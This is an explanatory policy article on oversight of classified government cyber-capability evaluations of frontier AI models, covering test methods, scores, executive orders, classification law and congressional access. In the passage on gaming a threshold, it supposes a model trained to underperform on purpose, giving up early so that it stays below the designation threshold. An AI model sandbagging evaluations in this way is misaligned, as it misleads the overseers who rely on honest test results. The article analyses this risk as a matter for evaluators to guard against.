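# Public accountability for classified safety evaluations of frontier AI models

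## Classified evaluations and what the public is told about them

Governments test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. An evaluation is a structured test of this kind, together with the judgement testers draw from it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this work in the United States, and the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is in Britain. Some evaluations end in a public report. In others, officials classify part of the work, formally marking the methods, thresholds or results as secret because disclosure could damage national security. Only people with authorisation and a need to know may see the classified material.

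In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The results can affect when a company releases a model and who receives it first. The public cannot read the test, even though a wrong result harms them whether officials approve a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actors here are the agencies that test, the companies that build the models and the officials who act on the results. They answer to three forums. Legislators can summon officials and change budgets or laws.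 Courts can order an agency to release records or overturn its decision. The public has the vote, the press and the choice of which products to use. All three depend on the actors for information and cannot ask about a test they do not know exists.

### A cyber test from start to finish

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on July 16 and planned to make it open-weight, so that anyone could download and run it. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the findings on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The report is short enough for a reader to follow from the tasks to the scores.

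The testers set two kinds of task. The first, ExploitBench, is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Testers count how many of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The second was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 machines with weaknesses planted in it. Its attack path has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI uses narrow tasks to measure particular skills and ranges to measure whether a model can plan and sustain a long attack by itself.

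A low score can mean that a model is weak or that testers did too little to draw out its ability, so the testers' effort matters as much as the tasks. On the range, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Kimi K3 had ten attempts. The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models used for comparison, so that refusals would not hide what those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

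Such settings can change a model's scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, found that mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without the developer's prompt. It also noted that CAISI's scores on a common software test tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. No settled standard exists to remove these differences. When NIST asked for comments on draft guidance early in 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

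Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never ran code of its own choosing, which the strongest models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the range, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two other models had done so in six and seven of ten. The testers added that the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way through, so a success there shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in.

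With only ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide: about 0.3% to 45% for one success, and 26% to 88% for six.

The published assessment reports only scores, and someone has to set a threshold before a score can lead to a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that officials want early access to any model that completes the range in at least half its attempts. The model with six successes would qualify, although its true success rate could easily be below half, and Kimi K3 would fall well short. If the threshold were a single success, Kimi K3 would qualify too. Readers who know the scores but not the threshold cannot tell whether officials followed their own rule. If the scores are also withheld, readers know only the decision.

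Publication also lets outsiders find unexplained discrepancies. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which it completed on July 8, gives that model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, plus or minus 0.9. The Kimi K3 assessment gives the same model 24% on the same test, with no comment on the difference. The cause may simply be a different setting, but anyone can ask about it because both numbers are public.

### Three reasons a result may be missing

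Classification is only one reason the public may not see a result. An agency can also withhold information that nobody has classified. CAISI does this with some of its test questions. Its GLM-5.2 report describes a private set of 30 requests for help with malicious hacking and gives the results, but leaves out the requests. Withholding such questions makes technical sense because a developer could train a model on published ones, and later scores would then mean little.

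A company's trade secrets are commercially valuable facts that it takes care to keep from competitors, such as a model's design, its training data, or the existence of an unannounced product. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for US legislators, observed in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies joining the new federal process may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and their own adversarial tests.

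A single report on an unreleased model could contain unclassified findings, classified passages and trade secrets, and different people control the release of each. An agency can publish its own unclassified findings at any time. Classified passages need an official with the power to declassify them, and a company will normally expect a say over its trade secrets. People dispute how much of the secrecy is justified, but an explanation for withholding material is incomplete unless it identifies which kind of secret is involved.

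A "classified environment" is a facility or computer system that the government has approved for secret material. Running a test there does not by itself make the result classified.

### CAISI's public record, and the "more than 40" evaluations

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an executive order President Joe Biden signed in 2023. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service later noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reproduced its new list of duties, which included leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security.

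Under its first name, the office published accounts of pre-release model tests it ran jointly with its British counterpart. After the renaming, its public reports on particular models covered Chinese ones: several from DeepSeek, then Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST described as the most capable Chinese model at its release, and then DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. As of early June 2026, NIST's news list showed no CAISI report devoted to the capabilities of an American model after the renaming. The public record on American models had therefore become sparser a year before anyone told CAISI to stop publishing.

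On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the total included work both before and after release, and some of the models remained unreleased. The announcement doesn't support reading the total as a count of published reports or of tests in classified settings. NIST's news list shows only a handful of published model evaluations up to that point, so most of the 40 have no public report.

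NIST wrote that the new agreements "support testing in classified environments", which describes what the agreements allow. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) turned this into a definite prediction that the models would be tested in such environments. NIST's wording is the better guide, but neither source gives the number of earlier evaluations that took place there.

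The Commerce Department took the announcement off its website in May, shortly after it went up, and gave no explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of government computer systems. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to act. The Department of War had to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. The departments had to consult the director of NIST, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

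Paragraph (a) requires a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting White House and other officials. The definition does not consider biological or chemical risks. Officials have discretion to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

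Paragraph (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom they help to select. The release to these partners may come before the public launch, though news reports often describe the period simply as 30 days before release. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which cover everything, including the developer's secrets.

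The word "classified" appears in paragraph (a) but not in (b). Going by the text alone, the benchmarking process has to be secret, but the framework that sets out how companies take part does not.

Under paragraph (c), the section gives no authority to require a licence or clearance before release. A later clause provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

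In Bovens's terms, the order names an actor but hardly any forum. The NSA director must consult colleagues inside the executive branch, but no provision obliges anyone to inform Congress, publish the threshold, give reasons for a designation or issue even a short public summary. Paragraph (b) also leaves open who decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, since the sentence about the NSA director most naturally refers to the threshold itself. Officials could still brief legislators or publish summaries without breaching the order.

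### The halt in publication, and what has appeared since

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, the Journal also reported that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and that White House officials had ordered the May announcement removed. The Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

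Transformer reported that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's strongest models days before June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force them offline, and that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. CAISI has published no report of that work, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had evidence and set it aside or never had much evidence. The public can see more of UK AISI's work. According to Transformer, the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe their new models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

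CAISI has nevertheless published assessments and guidance since June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) went online on July 17 with a 21-page full report, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On November 24, CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

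The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), dated November 8, therefore overstates the case when it says the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST's news list in early December shows no new assessment of any model after Kimi K3, and none devoted to an American model since the order. The two July reports are consistent with either an exception for Chinese models or a ban that officials relaxed for a few weeks. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

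The July reports include American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, all with system-level safeguards off, next to 21.4% for the Chinese model. It also places models on a common scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. CAISI, a government tester with special access to the American models, published these results because it wanted a comparison for a foreign model. The results cover only the American models' cyber abilities, and the reports contain no judgment on whether the government considers those models safe to release or whether any of them passed the threshold in the order.

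### A finished framework that nobody outside may read

The 60 days ended on August 1, and officials finished the voluntary framework by then or within days. On August 4 they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that the companies agreed to the framework and that the administration had no plan to publish it.

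The framework's text is not public, so outsiders know its contents only from leaks, which they cannot check against the original. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. A mixed group of officials reviews each model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, and even companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one.

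The framework was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described it as confidential, a weaker term than classified, and reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The public heard that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. He called the process "productive" but did not disclose the tasks, scores or threshold, or what the government concluded.

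### From Commerce towards the White House

CAISI's leadership and name changed over the same months. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) treated the change as a branding exercise. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, so anyone searching for its record now has to look under three names.

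The chain of command is hard to follow. On October 12 The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the story, said that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, and that a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend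 how the government should respond to AI risks.

Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could give the centre, which has a budget of $10 million, more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials close to the president might soften or suppress findings that displease the industry. Neither side has public evidence that any finding has been altered, and outsiders would struggle to detect a change without the original.

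The web page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still lists a duty to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. The order gives the NSA director authority over the classified threshold. A legislator who wants to know why the government treated a particular model as it did may therefore have to question a Commerce office without a permanent head, an intelligence agency and at least two White House officials, and the order requires none of them to answer.

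## Deciding what must be secret, and for how long

American classification rests mainly on a presidential order rather than a statute. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets one system for all federal agencies and remains in force. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises classification, issued new appeal procedures under the order. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the office's director described the order as the source of the classification rules. The same rules apply to war plans and to the NSA's benchmark for AI models.

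### What officials may classify

An official may classify information only when four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads, others whom the president designates, and officials who receive it from them in writing. The information must be produced by or for the government, or the government must own or control it. The subject must fall into one of eight categories. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. An official with significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified.

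The categories cover nearly all of what AI testers do. They include cryptology, technology related to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. The damage condition therefore has to provide most of the restraint on classification. It is easy to satisfy on paper, because the official must be "able to" describe the damage but need only cite a category as the written reason on the document. The expected harm also sets the classification level: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

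Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of material that needs no protection. An agency that botched a test, or cleared a model that later caused harm, may not use classification to hide the fact. But the ban covers only the purpose of classification, so if a report that embarrasses an agency also contains a working attack on a power grid, the agency may lawfully classify the attack.

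Enforcement happens almost entirely inside the government. ISOO's director can require an agency to declassify material, although the agency can appeal to the president. People with authorised access can challenge a marking, and the order forbids retribution against them. Officials who wrongly classify information can face discipline. The order gives outsiders no right they can enforce in court, although a judge may examine a classification in a freedom of information case.

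Officials must mark each document to show which portions are classified and which are not. If the secret material is a small part of an otherwise unclassified document, they must put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. A 40-page evaluation with two secret paragraphs should therefore have a nearly complete public version. However, officials can withhold more by classifying a collection of individually harmless facts, which they may do if the facts together reveal something damaging.

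Most people who mark documents don't make a fresh judgement about damage. They copy markings from earlier documents or follow a classification guide, a practice called derivative classification. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. If the NSA writes a guide under which all frontier-model scores are Secret, every later report of those scores will be marked Secret too, including reports on models that nobody has built yet. Agencies must review their guides periodically and publish an unclassified version of the results, which legislators and journalists can ask for.

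### When a company's results can become secret

Developers test their own models long before any agency sees them. Officials can classify those results only if the government has some claim to them, however dangerous they are. The government has a claim if the NSA or CAISSI runs the test, or a contractor runs it for an agency. If a developer runs the NSA's benchmark on its own computers, results that reveal the classified tasks would have to carry the same markings as the tasks.

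The order does not cover a company that designs a test, pays for it and keeps the results to itself. The case is harder when the company sends its report to an agency. The order does not define "control", and holding a copy of a report is not obviously the same as controlling the information in it. The more natural reading is that officials may classify what they add, such as a comparison with intelligence about foreign hackers, while the company may still publish its original report unless it has agreed not to.

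A joint evaluation may be harder to release than one that CAISI does alone. If the United States and Britain agree to keep a test and its results in confidence, what American officials produce counts as "foreign government information" under the order, which presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such information damages national security.

Much of the most sensitive material may stay secret without being classified. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses, and said they would not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). As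 far as is publicly known, no official has classified the findings. A reporter who wants them would have to persuade the companies, and could not rely on the limits in the classification order.

### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs nuclear information, and Executive Order 13526 leaves it unchanged. The Act protects "Restricted Data" until the government declassifies it. This category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is protected whoever produced it, and no official first has to find that disclosure would damage national security, so lawyers often call it "born secret".

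The rules for Restricted Data reverse the usual starting point for an AI evaluation. A model's explanation of how to break into a network is unclassified until an authorized official classifies it, but an accurate, still-secret detail of a nuclear bomb's design may be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on a company's screen.

Nobody has settled whether the Act can bind private people who work from public sources. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on the question. For now, a developer that tests for nuclear risks has to take legal advice before publishing even its own transcripts. It would not need that advice for most cyber tests.

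### Ten parts of an evaluation

Officials must mark documents portion by portion, so they should decide separately whether each part of an evaluation needs to be secret. The parts differ in how much harm disclosure could do and how much outsiders need them.

| Part | Harm from disclosure | Value for accountability | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Almost none | Very high: courts and legislators need it to judge whether officials acted lawfully | Publish in full |
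| Participants | Low for agencies and companies; higher for individual staff, whom spies could target | High: exposes conflicts of interest and favouritism | Name organisations once the model is public; withhold staff names |
| Risk areas | Low for broad areas; higher for narrow topics that reflect intelligence | High: shows what nobody tested | Publish broad areas |
| Threshold | Moderate: developers could aim just below it | High: outsiders need it to check consistent treatment | Publish a definition in words; release any secret number when officials replace it |
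| Method | Low for the general design; high for government hacking techniques | High: a score means little without the testers' settings and effort | Publish the design, number of attempts and safeguards; classify techniques |
| Test items | High: developers could train on them, and some are usable attacks | Moderate: a cleared reviewer can inspect them for the public | Withhold until the test is retired; publish harmless samples |
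| Scores | Low for totals; higher for results on each technique | High | Publish totals with their margins of error |
| Dissents | Low without names and technical detail, though staff may become less candid | Very high: shows whether a confident summary hides a dispute | Publish the substance without names |
| Vulnerabilities found | Very high before repair | Moderate | Publish the number at once and details after repair |
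| Decision | Low once the model is public; commercial harm before that | Very high: people live with its effects | Publish with reasons when it takes effect |

These defaults can conflict. If officials publish every model's score and announce which models are covered, readers can work out roughly where the threshold lies, for example when a model scoring 41% is not covered and one scoring 44% is. Publishing scores in broad bands, such as 30–50%, and still announcing the decisions is better than withholding everything, which the rule on collections of harmless facts would allow. Readers lose some precision but can still ask why officials treated two similar models differently.

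Not every test item that must be withheld needs to be classified. A mathematics question loses its value as a test if it leaks into training data, but its release would hardly damage national security. Agencies can keep such items private without classifying them, as CAISI did with its hacking requests.

The choice of participants needs more attention than it usually gets. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as "trusted partners" with early access under the June order. Early access can be worth a great deal to a security company, so legislators and rival companies have good reason to ask how officials chose that company.

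### The arguments for secrecy

The White House has offered little argument of its own for withholding its framework for companies. An official confirmed in August that the framework was not classified, but added that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no reply. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether national security was among them. The June order does not require publication, and officials have an obvious interest in protecting what companies tell them in confidence. That interest justifies removing company secrets from the text, but not withholding the rules themselves. Officials have left the framework unclassified, so they have made no formal finding that its release would damage national security.

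Others have made a better case for secrecy. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) pointed out that a published framework could show sophisticated adversaries what reviewers check and what they miss. Merve Hickok, head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a critic of the June order, accepts part of this argument. Her *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) said that classifying the benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

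The argument for secrecy is sound for a list of techniques, because a gap in the list could guide an attacker. It is much weaker for the existence of a review, the agencies that conduct it, its timetable or the definition of a covered model. Seven weeks after Trump signed the order, CAISI and UK AISI published far more than that about Kimi K3, including the number of attempts and the length of the attack path.

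Developers might also game a known threshold. Suppose officials designate any model that completes a cyber range in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would have about a 62% chance of being designated. If its developer lowered the rate to 40%, perhaps by training the model to give up early on such tasks, the chance would fall to about 37%. A developer that did not know the threshold could not tell whether the effort was worthwhile.

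Keeping the threshold secret can prevent gaming only if developers don't know it, but Executive Order 14409 allows officials to share assessments with them "as appropriate". A company that learns the scores and designations of three successive models can estimate the threshold. Secrecy would then keep the number only from the public, who can't game the test anyway. Testers can reduce the risk of gaming more directly by changing the tasks, using several different ones, and looking for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose.

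The best reason for classification is that the NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If its benchmark uses flaws or techniques the agency still relies on, publishing results for each task could reveal them. Semafor's Reed Albergotti agreed that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence and contrasted it with public methods for approving drugs and testing cars. But he thought the real use of the guidelines was to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help with both cyber attack and defence. He thought the government would want to keep that work private anyway.

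Gaining a head start is a fair reason for the government to hide what it learns while the head start lasts, but a poor reason to hide the rules. An agency that examines a model for this purpose has not necessarily certified it as safe, so officials should say publicly whether a review is meant to gain a head start or to certify safety.

### What the critics concede and what they want

Most critics accept some secrecy. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, accepted it for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. He wanted officials to publish the criteria and the definitions of terms such as "covered model" and "state of the art", because a hidden process invites suspicion that approval depends on political favour. He added that a sound evaluation should also help those who deploy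 a model tell whether a failure came from poor implementation or from a problem in the model that nobody could have foreseen.

In a letter sent to Trump on September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and more than two dozen other groups made a similar concession. The signatories, who included the free-market R Street Institute and the left-leaning Public Citizen, accepted that officials might withhold parts of the framework for national security, but insisted that they disclose its standards, requirements, structure and "operational details". Disclosing operational details goes beyond what Londoño asked for and could reveal information useful to attackers. The groups' case would be stronger if they had said which details they meant.

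Some of the critics' concerns are about law more than testing. Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label, which comes from a benchmark it cannot see or contest. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

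If officials can in practice keep a model off the market, companies and courts need to know what rule those officials are applying, even if the administration can say that the framework is voluntary and that the June order disclaims any licence. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) says that by December Axios was describing the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime" and reporting that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

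Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the public cannot scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. Publishing definitions, Londoño's remedy, would let readers judge whether the government had chosen a sensible rule, but it would not solve this problem. Officials could define a dangerous cyber capability clearly and still measure it badly, with too few attempts or outdated tasks. To meet Ibrahim's objection, they would also have to publish much of the method and let a cleared reviewer examine the rest.

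### Release after a delay

Some parts of an evaluation are dangerous for only a limited time. Executive Order 13526 already requires officials who classify information to set a date or event for declassification, based on how long the information will remain sensitive. If they cannot settle on an earlier date, the normal limit is ten years, or up to 25 if the sensitivity requires it. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, unless an agency has approval to exempt them. ISOO (2026) issued an updated notice in August on which agencies may exempt information at 25, 50 and 75 years. Agencies can seek exemptions for information that would harm U.S. cryptologic systems or expose current vulnerabilities, and some cyber evaluations could qualify on both grounds.

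One or two years of secrecy would suit most scores and thresholds better than ten. If the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro is typical, then a year after a secret American model gets an alarming score, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar one. The rules already let officials choose an earlier date.

Tying the end of secrecy to an event can fit the danger more closely than setting a date. For an ordinary software flaw, secrecy could end a few months after a repair is released, once users have had time to install it. ExploitBench shows that this works, since the test is public and every flaw in it already has a patch. Choosing an event is harder for encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch the encryption on their own systems by mid-2027, but other organisations may take longer, and an attacker who has stored old encrypted messages could still read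 them after everyone has switched. Officials would have to consider those messages as well as the systems in use.

An event meant to trigger declassification may also never happen. A manufacturer may go out of business without repairing its product, or an agency may never retire a test. Officials should therefore pair every event with a final date and declassify at whichever comes first. Declassification only removes the marking. The agency does not have to post the document, and a company may still claim trade secrets in it.

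Mandatory declassification review lets people ask sooner. A requester identifies a document precisely enough for the agency to find it, and the agency must release whatever no longer meets the standard for classification, unless another law protects it. The procedure has awkward limits for AI evaluations:

- Only individual US citizens and permanent residents can use it with an intelligence agency such as the NSA, so an advocacy group would need one of its members to file.
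- It excludes information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit, so a requester may have to choose between the two routes.
- It excludes information that originated with the serving president's own staff. If White House officials take over the work of CAISSI, some new records may fall outside it.

A requester who loses can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose decisions bind agencies unless the president overrules them. According to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline for an initial response or a final decision. Under the new procedures, the panel will vote on whether to send those cases back, and its staff will track them. The queue may shrink, but someone who asks why officials restricted a model last month probably won't get an answer through an appeal while the model is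 still in use.

### The surveillance-court precedent

Congress has once before required the executive branch to publish or summarise a whole class of secret decisions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews national security surveillance, mostly in secret, and its opinions can settle what a statute allows. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the NSA's mass collection of call records and addressed the secret legal interpretations behind such programmes.

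Section 402 of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 1872) requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to consult the attorney general and review every opinion from the court that contains a significant interpretation of law. The director must then publish the opinion "to the greatest extent practicable", though a redacted version is enough. The director may withhold a whole opinion if national security or the protection of intelligence sources requires it, but only after publishing an unclassified summary by the attorney general. The summary must explain the legal interpretation and, as far as security allows, the context and the laws on which the court relied. It must also state that the attorney general wrote it and that it is not part of the opinion.

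The law thus forbids complete silence about any opinion it covers. But the government read its coverage narrowly. The American Civil Liberties Union reported the government's position that the duty did not apply to rulings older than the Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the older opinions in April 2016. According to the EFF, more than a year after the Act passed, officials had not used it to release any opinion from before June 2015. EFF's *Plaintiff’s Reply ISO Cross MPSJ* (2018) shows that the group was still in court in October 2018 over six significant opinions that the government had withheld in full.

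In 2024, Congress required the director to finish a review within 180 days of starting it, but the section sets no date by which the review must start. The same gap in a law on AI evaluations would let officials postpone publication indefinitely without missing a deadline. The deadline should run from a date that officials cannot easily move, such as the day they restrict a model or allow its release. Congress would also have to state whether the duty covers earlier evaluations, such as the more than 40 that CAISI had completed by May 2026.

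The precedent suits legal and policy explanations better than technical findings, which are harder to separate from the classified information behind them. A court can often explain what a statute means without naming the target of the surveillance, and officials could likewise explain their legal authority, their definition of a covered model and their reasons for a decision without disclosing any test items.

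The two cases also differ in who writes the document being summarised. The attorney general summarises an opinion by independent judges, who know its contents. If the NSA summarised its own evaluation, it would both run the test and choose which findings the public could read.

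## Giving the results to legislators

If the NSA decides which of its findings to publish, someone outside the agency needs to compare the published findings with the full evaluation. Members of Congress are the obvious choice because they can lawfully read classified material and they set the NSA's budget. But few of them are likely to see the full evaluation.

### The committees

No single committee oversees the testing of AI models. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department and therefore CAISSI, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) noted. The NSA answers to the intelligence committees and, because it is part of the Department of War, to the armed services committees. Other committees handle export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

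| Question | Agency | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the testers run the evaluation? | CAISSI | Commerce | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Where is the classified threshold, and why? | NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |
| Why did officials restrict a model's export? | Commerce Department | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| What should hospitals and power companies do? | Federal cybersecurity agency | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |

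A senator on the Commerce Committee could learn how CAISSI tested a model and still not know what score would have led officials to restrict it. A select committee on AI could follow one model from the test to the decision. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January, has not ruled out creating one. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

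### Access for members and their staff

By long-standing practice, members of Congress are eligible for classified information because of their office, without security vetting, although officials and committees can still ask whether a member needs a particular document. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) reports that before receiving classified information, House members must swear not to disclose it without authority, that senators take no such oath, and that staff generally need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

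Most members would need technical help to judge an AI evaluation, but the rules limit that help. A representative is allowed two cleared aides, and neither may see Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category for material that could reveal intelligence sources and methods. If the NSA puts its benchmark in that category, a representative would have to read it without help from personal staff. Senators are allowed two cleared aides, or three if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services.

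Committee staff therefore do most of the expert reading, and the committee's chair decides which staff positions need a clearance. The House does not allow interim clearances, so an AI specialist hired by a new chair in January 2027 could wait some time for a full clearance.

Committee rules also determine who else can read a document. The House Intelligence Committee can give a member from outside the committee full access, partial access, only a briefing, or nothing. It can forbid notes, and can limit access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee promises access to any representative who asks and has a need to know. If the NSA sent the same evaluation to both committees, a representative on neither would have a better chance of reading it by asking Armed Services.

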